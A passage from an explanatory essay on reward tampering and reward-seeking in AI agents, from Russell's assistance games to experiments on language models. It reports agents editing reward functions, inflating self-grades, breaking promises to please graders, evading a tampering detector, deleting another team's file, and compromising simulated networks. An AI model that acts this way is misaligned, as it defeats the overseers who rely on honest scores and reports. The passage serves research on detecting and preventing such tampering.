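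Holtman's agent also plans as if the payload will never change, which he calls "bureaucratic blindness". In one simulation, just before the update, it stopped production to build extra petrol machinery that it never used. In another, it skipped maintenance on the electric machinery, which broke soon after people asked for electric cars. Holtman fixed the maintenance problem by adding a penalty to the payload.

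The agent is indifferent to the signals it receives from the terminal, but it might take the terminal apart for spare parts, so the hardware still needs protection.

### A press as information

An agent with Holtman's terminal is indifferent to a change of goal, but it has no incentive to find out what people want. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes an agent that has this incentive. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, but it is initially uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behaviour.

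Russell (2017) argues in conference slides that the usual mathematical framework for reinforcement learning is wrong because reward signals aren't actual rewards. A signal is something a person does that gives the agent information about the true reward. In workshop slides from the same year, Russell says that treating signals this way avoids the wireheading problem, since an agent that hijacks the signal only loses information.

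Suppose the greenhouse robot thinks the keeper is equally likely to want tomatoes or flowers. The right crop is worth 100 points and the wrong one is worth nothing. If her button works, the robot can find out which she wants and expects 100 points. If the robot jams the button, it has to guess and expects 50. The same uncertainty gives the robot a reason to let her switch it off, because she may know it is making a mistake.

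Everitt and colleagues call this *direct learning*. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct-learning agent goes straight to the user, provided it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. Under assumptions like those for planning with the current rule, its only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make that feedback more informative. This is a much better motive than wanting a high number, but it can still lead to harm, since the agent might interrogate the user by force.

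### Forging the evidence

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne object that an agent learning its goal from data faces the same ambiguity as one that maximises reward. The robot can't rule out that the keeper only wants it to register a press. If it takes that possibility seriously, it has a reason to interfere with whatever procedure people use to tell it about its goal. They see a similar danger in approximate solutions to *assistance games*, the formal version of Russell's proposal.

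*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a related danger, in which the agent shifts the evidence towards goals that are easier to satisfy. Suppose the keeper is equally likely to want tomatoes, which would earn the robot 100 points, or orchids, which would earn it 40 because they are hard to grow. The robot's expected score is 70 if it asks her which she wants, but 100 if it forges a request for tomatoes and then treats it as genuine.

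A robot that takes its own forgery into account gains nothing from it, because it still thinks orchids are equally likely. The dispute is therefore about whether the agent interprets tampered evidence correctly. The agent never observes the true reward, so it can't learn the right interpretation from experience, and its designers have to supply it. They might tell the agent to assume that people act roughly rationally to get what they want. But Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't fit data the agent has tampered with.

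In 2017, Everitt and colleagues reported that researchers disagreed about whether such agents were vulnerable. In their example, a robot in one of two rooms always sees a person choose an action that suggests she wants to stay there. Either she does, or the robot's perception fails in that room, and the robot can't find out which by observing from the other room. If it considers a fault less likely, it stays forever, possibly in the wrong room. This example needed a much more elaborate setup than the shower example, so agents like Russell's may be harder to mislead than ordinary ones.

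The most direct reply is to add independent feedback, such as a question asked in the laboratory. This works if the agent already accepts that all the sources report what people want. But it doesn't refute the idea that people want the agent to register a particular set of reports.

The designers could also have the agent pursue the goal people would have given it if it had followed some harmless policy, such as going to the user and waiting there. This is close to the solution for the wristbands. Forging a request doesn't change what the keeper would have said under the harmless policy, and the agent can estimate her answer from how she normally gives feedback. However, the agent may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under that policy.

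Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this with an agent that ignores possible changes to its learning process when it plans. If the agent starts to misread people, its designers can replace that process, and the agent has no reason to stop them. This seems the most useful reply in practice, because the designers don't have to get the interpretation right the first time. It still depends on the agent planning as intended, which is hard to guarantee in a trained system.

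### Means and ends

An agent can misread what people want even when nobody tampers with anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, a helpful assistant should cook more vegetables, but if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

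Common methods of reward learning ask people to compare short clips of behaviour, and assume that people choose the clip with more reward in it. But people also care about where a clip leads. A clip that ends at the foot of the staircase that leads to the goal looks better than one that ends in a cupboard, even if neither contains anything valuable. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way and each clip is a single step, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. The agent then gets rewarded for being in a promising position, whether or not it goes on to achieve anything valuable.

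Marklund and colleagues show that this can be disastrous, even though promising positions usually lead to good results. Their example is a world with three states. The agent spends a long time in a common state worth 0, passes through an intermediate state worth −1, reaches a valuable goal and returns to the common state. It can also choose to stay in the intermediate state.

Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the agent spends 100 steps on average in the common state. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward for the intermediate state is 1 instead of −1, the full cycle earns about 0.21 per step in learned reward, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

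Similarly, in an earlier experiment by other researchers, an agent trained on a learned reward in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and finishing the level would have ended the game.

Marklund and colleagues expect trouble where valuable states are hard to revisit and the steps towards them are easy to repeat. They admit that their exact definition of the error probably won't hold in real settings, and leave a more general theorem for later work. Learning methods could account for people's expectations about the future, but they may not be able to separate means from ends perfectly, and in the paper's example even slightly confusing the two is enough to cause trouble.

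One example concerns shutdown. Suppose people want an agent to switch itself off, and it learns to value each step towards doing so. It may then keep taking those steps but never finish, because switching off would end the reward.

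## Do trained agents want the signal, the button or the task?

An agent that keeps taking steps towards switching itself off, but never does it, has learned to want something that lies on the way to its designers' goal. Training with a reward channel can produce the same mistake at several points. When the greenhouse plants are healthy, the keeper presses her button, and a 1 appears in the memory cell. Training might produce a robot that wants healthy plants, the button press or the 1. All three robots look after the plants while the channel works. But if the keeper falls ill, the first keeps watering, the second looks for somebody else to press the button, and the third looks for a battery to connect to the wire.

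### What a reward strengthens

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target. In his example, a person presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment, the AI's network is mostly running computations for recognising the rubbish, gripping it and finding the bin. The learning algorithm makes those computations more likely to run again in similar situations. It strengthens computations about the button only if they were already helping to steer the AI.

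Suppose the AI later learns how the button works and considers pressing it. Pressing it would strengthen the AI's tendency to press, and it would then put away less rubbish. Since it wants the rubbish put away, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks this is also why most people don't seek out addictive drugs, which would make them care less about the other things they value. He adds that an AI that hits the button by chance early in training will learn to hit it again, so designers should keep the button out of reach until the AI can foresee the effect.

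Turner argues that training can select for agents that get high reward without producing agents that want reward. Evolution, for example, selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly want other things. If an AI gets reward exactly when the floor is clean, selecting for reward equally selects for clean floors.

Another objection relies on proofs that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. These proofs apply only if the agent tries everything. A person who learned this way would have to sample every drug, and a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

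Turner meant his argument to apply to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a world model. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, and suspects that whether an agent would do so depends on how much of its thinking consists of searching through plans when it makes a decision. He has also withdrawn part of the argument. In 2022 he asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. By 2025 he had realised that language models read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

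### How a button gets the credit

Steven Byrnes considers a different kind of learner, a planner whose value function has to predict reward, so credit goes to whatever predicts reward best.

Suppose the keeper presses the button after eight out of ten inspections that find healthy plants and misses the other two because she is distracted. Reward follows every press. If the value function is based only on the plants, its best prediction is 0.8 each time, with a mean squared error of 0.16. If it is based on the press, the error is zero. Learning therefore shifts the credit to the press. The plants still have a value of 0.8, but only because they usually lead to a press. Byrnes compares this to walking upstairs to fetch a sweater, which people do to get the sweater even if they don't enjoy the walk.

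Byrnes thinks his claim and Turner's are both correct. Turner denies that every trained agent will want the button. Byrnes claims only that designers can make one kind of agent want it if they follow his procedure, which keeps the button in plain view.

The difference also affects what happens after training. *Two notions of a goal* separates learning what to aim for from acting on the aims learned. After deployment, an agent with a training cut-off only acts on the aims it has learned, while an agent that learns continually does both at once. So a trained network might keep watering the plants for years after the last button press, whereas Byrnes's agent should lose interest in them once it understands that the presses have stopped.

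Unlike an addict, Byrnes's agent is supposed to have no competing drives that would make it want to lose its craving. That may be hard to achieve with a language model, which learns many habits from text before anyone uses a button to reward it.

A slightly smarter agent might also trace the reward past the button to the wire. If a loose connection makes one press in a hundred fail, the pulse in the wire predicts reward better than the press does. Credit should then move to the pulse, and then to the memory cell, by the same logic that favoured the button over the plants.

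Byrnes thinks the agent probably won't come to want reward itself, though he can't rule it out. Hungry people want food, not the brain signals that make food rewarding, and learning about those signals doesn't usually change what they want for dinner. This seems right, because knowing how a wire works is different from having got a reward through it. But a single short circuit that delivered reward without a button press could lead the value function to credit the wire with the reward, so his argument is stronger for a channel that has never malfunctioned.

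### An agent that has to learn each new job

Turner's AI can keep wanting clean floors because it has only ever had one job. The agent in Michael Cohen's argument keeps getting unfamiliar jobs, so it can't already want the goal of each new one. It has to infer the goal from something it observes, such as an instruction or a score. If its earlier jobs had little in common except that reward followed success, "do whatever brings the reward" fits them all.

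Turner had noticed this possibility himself. If an agent solves mazes and writes sonnets, only the mazes reinforce its maze-solving habits, while both tasks could reinforce its thoughts about reward. But he pointed out that motives other than wanting reward would produce the same choices.

For example, the goal "do what the person who set the job intended" also fits every job, unless training rewarded something that person didn't intend. Each such mistake favours an agent that follows the reward over one that follows the intention. Cohen's argument is therefore strongest when an agent is good at many jobs and its graders are often wrong. The argument shows that the agent needs evidence about its goal, but not that it must want that evidence for its own sake.

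### Early experiments

In a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues, the Anthropic model occasionally edited its own reward function, in about one trial in 730. Turner counts this low rate as support for his prediction, since the researchers had deliberately prepared the model to tamper. But the model without that preparation never tampered, so the training had an effect. The model is now several generations old, so the rate is weak evidence about current models.

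A year later Africa and Ting ran their self-grading experiments on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had 500 rounds of training on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. In the control condition, the models gave no grades and the reward was an outside measure of accuracy. In the "honest" condition, the models graded themselves but the grades did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the models' own grades were the reward.

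Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward. When the grade didn't set the reward, inflation was close to zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic, where right answers are clear. Mistral-7B still got about 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do the task and exaggerate its grades at the same time.

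The 0.55 may overstate how much the models inflated their grades. ROUGE, the accuracy score for summaries, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, and even the control condition scored only about 0.20. A model that gave a reasonable summary a grade of 0.75 would therefore seem to inflate it by 0.55. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, because the models had the same instructions in both. Making the grade the reward added about 0.37.

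That is good evidence about incentives but little evidence about what the models wanted. High grades brought reward, so the algorithm made them more probable. Turner's account predicts this just as well as the theory that the models wanted reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most informative experiment so far changes a model's beliefs about what brings reward and tests whether its behaviour changes to match. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied models at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its work.

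The researchers used thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts to train the models to hold particular beliefs about the grader's preferences. One set of documents might describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, to ordinary loops. The researchers didn't state these preferences in the prompt because models often recognise this as a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, recognised such a prompt as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style.

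If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may simply have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about an invented European law that required comprehensions. It decided that the leadership must support the law, and complied. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model, with the grader and another authority on opposite sides:

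gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and the other authority wants loops) − (rate when the grader wants loops and the other authority wants comprehensions)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model sided with the authority it had learned to please. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its average gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

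The main subjects were copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points during reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training continued. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. In one version of the test, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. In the other, they described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

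| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early copy's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late copy's odds by about 68. The late copy usually followed the grader in both cases, even when OpenAI's leaders supposedly wanted the opposite. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a companion article, describes the same pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

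This is strong evidence that the late copy did not simply want to do what its developers intended. It also fits the idea that varied training reinforces attention to reward, since guessing what a grader will reward helps with many kinds of task. But the measurements cover a narrow range of tasks, mostly coding, and a model may attend to graders in those tasks but not in ordinary conversation. The documents may also have had side effects. Both early rates were well below the rate before the documents, perhaps because so much text about honesty made the model more honest.

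OpenAI later gave the released version of o3 safety training. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers who examined o3's reasoning says the biggest question is how much that training removed the tendency and how much it only hid it. The researcher writes that the tendency was "definitely not completely undone".

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished training environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. So the model was using that representation, but the experiment doesn't show for what purpose.

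### What a grader-follower might want

An agent that follows a grader's preferences could want either the signal or the button. One late checkpoint of o3 was asked for an odd number but answered 4 after noticing a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers. It may have wanted a high reward number in memory, which is the signal, or the grader's approval, which is closer to wanting the button pressed. It may also have learned to treat whatever a grader checks as the real task.

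A model could also want a good score as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least as plausible as a desire for reward on the current task. One is to influence which version of the model its developers deploy. A model with this motive would follow the grader as closely during training as one that wanted reward, but might behave very differently once its score no longer affected deployment.

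Researchers disagree about which kind of reward-seeking they are seeing. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers it more likely that current models try to please graders without an ulterior motive. The commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* thinks the right conclusion about o3 is "we can't tell what it is". The experiments support the second view, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both kinds.

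### Why cheating doesn't reveal a motive

Some of Turner's critics take cheating by language models as proof that the models optimise reward. Turner replies that the models mostly find unintended ways to complete a task, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program, and rarely tamper with the reward itself.

Cheating rates vary greatly among agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary work scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the ranking.

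| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The small differences between models mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The large ones are useful to anyone choosing an agent, but they don't show which models want reward most. The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, crosses a boundary, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. An agent might do that even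 if it wanted only to free up space.

Habit is another possible cause. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may learn to skip difficult tests without thinking about reward. A model that does seek reward may avoid cheating because it expects to be caught and penalized, so a rate of 0.8 percent could come from such a model or from one that wants to do the task.

Agents also copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. When the shared record was empty and agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Reward can't fully explain that, but the prospect of acceptance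 did matter, since agents copied accepted cheats more often.

Asking the models doesn't settle the question either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. In tests of hacking ability, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 percent of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

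### An experiment that could tell

To tell whether an agent wants the signal, the button or the task, an experimenter would have to break the channel in more than one place and give the agent a choice. Suppose the greenhouse robot has trained in the normal way, with the button in view. The experimenter switches off its learning, so that the test can't change what it wants, and makes sure it understands which links are broken. The robot then chooses between options that take equal effort.

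| Choice | Wants healthy plants | Wants the press | Wants the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy plants without a press, or a press on a dead wire with the plants left to wilt | Plants | Press | No preference |
| A press on a dead wire, or a battery on a live wire, with wilted plants either way | No preference | Press | Battery |
| Healthy plants without a press, or a battery on a live wire with the plants left to wilt | Plants | No preference | Battery |

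These choices must not give the robot lasting control of the channel. Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop his argument, points out that an AI might take the button just to stop people from changing its values. A robot that wants tomatoes could then look like one that wants button presses.

The experimenter should also repeat the test after convincing the robot that nobody will keep the score or use it for training. A robot that wants the number for its own sake should still choose the battery, while one that wants it as a means to later influence should stop choosing it. The experimenter could give a language model these beliefs through invented documents. The documents could describe a scoring system in which the grader's verdict and the recorded number sometimes differ, so that the model has to choose between them.

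Turner has said that a system would prove him wrong if it chose reward without the task more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself, provided this behaviour emerged from ordinary training. The late copy of o3 doesn't meet this standard because it tried to satisfy its grader rather than alter the score.

A commenter on Turner's argument proposed a test of whether the learning algorithm makes the difference. An agent does a simple task near its starting point in a small grid world. Later, a machine in a distant part of the grid sets a row of buttons, and their pattern determines the reward. The pattern reflects whether the agent succeeded in 99 percent of cases and is random in the rest, so an agent that learned to use the buttons could get slightly more reward than one that only did the task.

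If pushing buttons at random reduced reward, the commenter expected an agent trained by simple policy updates to learn the task and never touch the buttons. The commenter expected many agents that plan with a world model to learn to use the buttons, and agents built to explore to do so most often. Turner replied that he would predict roughly the same. Their remaining disagreement is largely about which of these agents future AI systems will resemble.

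## Can a channel be kept out of the agent's reach?

Designers who can't tell whether an agent wants the button press or the healthy plants can still try to keep it away from the button. Most simulated worlds can't be used to test this, because the reward travels through code that nothing in the world can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world in which movable objects carry the reward, so the agent can disturb the reward by moving them.

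### Rewards made of blocks

The agent moves around a three-dimensional room collecting apples. It receives feedback as numbers through pairs of blocks called registers. Each number is the distance between the two blocks in a pair along one axis. To send a reward of 1, a program places the second block one unit beyond the spot where the first block started. The agent can push, carry or throw either block.

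If the agent pushes the second block five units further away, it receives 6 instead of 1, but only once, because the program repositions that block for the next reward. If it drags the first block five units the other way, every later reward is also five units too high, because the program still measures from the first block's old position. If the blocks stand for a user, moving the second is like talking the user into one good rating, and moving the first is like changing what the user prefers.

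In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

In a companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the same team counted how often agents tampered. They counted an episode as tampering if the number received ever differed from the number sent by more than 10. A standard reward learner tampered in 78 percent of episodes and averaged 1.0 points. It went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. Another agent received the true rewards directly rather than through the blocks, so it had nothing to gain by moving them. It averaged 14.8 points but still disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes, so clumsiness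 alone produces a tampering rate of about 6 percent.

An agent can also corrupt a channel by accident. Agents that learned by imitation did not seek out the blocks, but when the demonstrations also arrived through blocks, their scores fell to between a quarter and a half of what they had been. Uesato and colleagues think the agents often bumped a block at random and then received the wrong demonstrations for the rest of the episode.

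### How far away is far enough?

Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples. When the blocks were too far away, the agents didn't explore enough to learn that moving them raised the reward. Distance can therefore protect a channel from an agent that discovers things by chance.

A channel is harder to keep out of reach when the agent can plan. In an early demonstration, *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) put an approximation of AIXI in a small maze with a tile that dispensed ordinary rewards. Another tile let the agent replace every future reward with the largest whole number the software could safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The agent, which planned six steps ahead, searched for the dispenser until the second tile came within six steps, then went straight to that tile. After that it did nothing useful, since every action earned the maximum reward.

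An agent's distance from the channel depends on how many decisions it needs to get there, not how many metres away it is. A robot that chooses one joint movement at a time may be thousands of decisions away from the keeper's office. If it chooses whole errands and leaves the details to a lower-level controller, it may be one decision away. In some jobs, the agent can't be kept away from the channel. A robot can stack crates without ever meeting its supervisor, but an assistant that talks to its user all day is always near the channel.

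### Asking about a different action

Uesato and colleagues wanted a method that would work even when the agent could reach the blocks. They started with short-horizon agents that learn only from a supervisor's approval of each action, like MONA agents without the immediate reward. In the apple room, the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, and it did not check for tampering.

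The short horizon by itself reduced tampering to between 18 and 26 percent of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm. Like the short-horizon agents that left the camera alone in the MONA experiments, these agents didn't go out of their way to tamper. But when collecting apples brought them next to a block, they picked it up.

*Decoupled approval* removes the gain from picking it up. It works as follows:

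1. The agent observes its situation, and its policy assigns a probability to each action.
2. The agent draws two actions from the policy independently, one to take and one to ask about.
3. It takes the first action and asks how good the second would be in the same situation.
4. The answer comes back through the blocks, which the agent may just have moved.
5. Training adjusts the probability of the action the agent asked about. The action it took gets no credit or blame.

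In symbols, the update is

θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ is the set of adjustable parameters of the policy π, α is the size of the adjustment, s is the situation, k is the action the agent asked about, and d̃ is the answer it received. The rest of the formula gives the direction to change the parameters to make k more probable.

One of the paper's examples is easy to move to the greenhouse. Suppose the keeper enters her answers on a dial. The robot can water a plant, which she scores 1, or nudge the dial, which she scores 0. Nudging adds 10 to whatever she enters. In standard training, the robot always asks about the action it takes, so it receives 1 for watering and 10 for nudging, and it learns to nudge. With decoupling there are four cases:

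| Action taken | Action asked about | Keeper's answer | Answer received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water | Water | 1 | 1 |
| Water | Nudge | 0 | 0 |
| Nudge | Water | 1 | 11 |
| Nudge | Nudge | 0 | 10 |

If the robot waters half the time and nudges half the time, the answers to its questions about watering average 6 and the answers about nudging average 5. Nudging has raised both averages by 5, so watering is still one point ahead. The extra 5 has no effect on average, because probabilities have to add up to one, so the policy can't make every action more probable. Uesato and colleagues prove that whenever tampering adds the same amount to every answer, the average update is exactly the same as without tampering.

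Some learning algorithms need a correction for this to work. One such algorithm keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and the robot's estimates may at some point favour nudging. The robot then both nudges and asks about nudging more often, so questions about nudging tend to coincide with inflated answers. A causal influence diagram would show no path from the question to the inflation, but the two are correlated because both depend on the current policy. The correction gives more weight to the answers to questions the robot rarely asks. In 100 runs of the two-action example, the corrected version favoured the right action more than 80 percent of the time in 98 runs. The uncorrected version did so in 15 runs, and learning from approval without decoupling did so in none.

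The results in the apple room were similar:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reward learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, value estimates | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, value estimates | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, direct policy updates | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, direct policy updates | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards without blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

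The best decoupled agent disturbed the blocks no more often than the agent with nothing to gain from them. This is good evidence that the method does what the proof predicts, at least for simple objects in a simulated room.

### When the answer depends on the question

The proof covers only tampering that shifts every answer equally, and Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the score only for questions about those same actions.

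Suppose the robot can hand the keeper a leaflet on the benefits of leaflets. This adds 10 to her answer when the robot asks about leaflets, but nothing when it asks about watering. If the robot hands out leaflets with probability p, her answers average 10p for leaflets and 1 for watering. Training therefore discourages leaflets if the robot starts out using them less than 10 percent of the time, and encourages them if it starts above that. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that the method can still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at the start, a condition that a persuasive language model might not meet.

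The supervisor also has to judge actions she never sees the agent take, which may be hard if their effects aren't obvious. The agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, and a person couldn't answer that many questions.

Decoupling isn't always necessary. In a second task, the supervisor had learned to disapprove of tampering. The standard reward learner tampered in 68 percent of episodes, but every agent that learned from approval tampered in 3 percent or fewer, with or without decoupling. So decoupling is most useful when the supervisor can't recognise tampering.

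### A detector the agent learned to evade

An alternative is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on labelled examples of tampering and honest behaviour. The network caught every episode with tampering when they tested it on a standard reward learner that wasn't in its training data. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended the episode whenever the network's estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%.

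The new agent took longer to start tampering, but it eventually tampered in 84 percent of episodes. It spun between the two blocks and moved each one a little at a time. In 46 percent of episodes, it tampered without the detector ending the episode. Its average score was 1.2, hardly better than with no detector.

The detector was accurate only for the kind of tampering it was built to detect, and the penalty gave the agent an incentive to find another kind. Designers could keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to deploy the finished agent. They could also combine it with decoupled approval, so that training at least doesn't reward tampering the detector misses.

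### Several readings of the same thing

Designers can also measure the same outcome in several ways. Suppose three probes report on a dry bed, and the robot earns a reward only if all three read wet. If it can fake each probe with an independent 90 percent chance of success, it fools all three about 73 percent of the time, so the extra probes are weak protection. But about 27 percent of its attempts leave the probes disagreeing, and the keeper can then see that something is wrong. After ten attempts, the chance that she has seen at least one disagreement is about 96 percent. An agent that controls the computer receiving all three readings can prevent any disagreement by faking them all at once.

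If the agent successfully fakes every reading, the keeper sees the same readings as if the bed were wet. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model's internal workings could reveal which readings were faked and which were real. They built four sets of text examples, in which each example has several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. In one set, the outcome is whether a program is correct, and the measurements are its tests. For example, a program that should add two numbers but only doubles the first passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

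In another set, short programs describe a vault that contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each change the vault, and three measurements then check for the diamond by its shine, hardness and printed description. In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock. The protector has already rigged the other two checks, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

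The detector may learn from a *trusted set* of simple examples, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger *untrusted set*, in which some measurements are fake but not labelled as such. This resembles the position of a designer who understood the agent's behaviour early in training but no longer does. The detector's score is the probability that it rates a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

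Most of the methods first train a model to predict the measurements. To predict them well, the model may have to represent the tampering internally. One method then trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise cases where the measurements disagree. It assumes that a failed attempt to fake the measurements looks similar, inside the model, to a successful one.

This method did best on a set of stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and sometimes deceives its auditors. It was still far from perfect, while a model trained on the right answers was nearly perfect. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond set. None closed much of the gap on the set of faulty programs, where the models could barely predict the measurements. That set also contained no failed attempts that left strong evidence of tampering.

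These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The largest of the models had about seven billion parameters, and the fakes came from templates and prompts rather than from an agent trying to avoid detection. Newer models might represent tampering more clearly. But an agent trained against such a detector might learn to evade it, like the agent that moved its blocks a little at a time.

Independent measurements can also be expensive. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and subtly alters the function that calculates its profit. The owners could detect this by selling all the firm's assets. If assets supposedly worth $1 million sell for only $10, the function is wrong. But selling everything regularly would lose money, so the owners may wait too long to check.

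### Channels on a company network

Many channels have no physical button. The reward may be an entry in a database, or the result of a test on another computer, and only ordinary network security protects it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of such security. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with fairly strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models compromised it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

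GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026). The conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

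Some defences still work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built from real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But before the model's release, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold. One way to reach that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

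These tests measure what a model can do when asked to break in, not whether it would break in for a reward. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. That matters to people using the model today, but a designer who guards a channel because the agent may want the reward can't rely on the agent's restraint.

It is safest to assume that the best current models can reach a database on an ordinary company network if they have access to the network and nobody is watching. Physical separation avoids this. If the keeper's button has its own wire to a training computer that isn't on any network, breaking into the company's network doesn't help the robot. Many robotics laboratories already keep the robot physically apart from the machines that calculate its rewards. Separation is harder for an agent whose job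 is to write software on the same machines that test it.

### Which ciphers does a token need?

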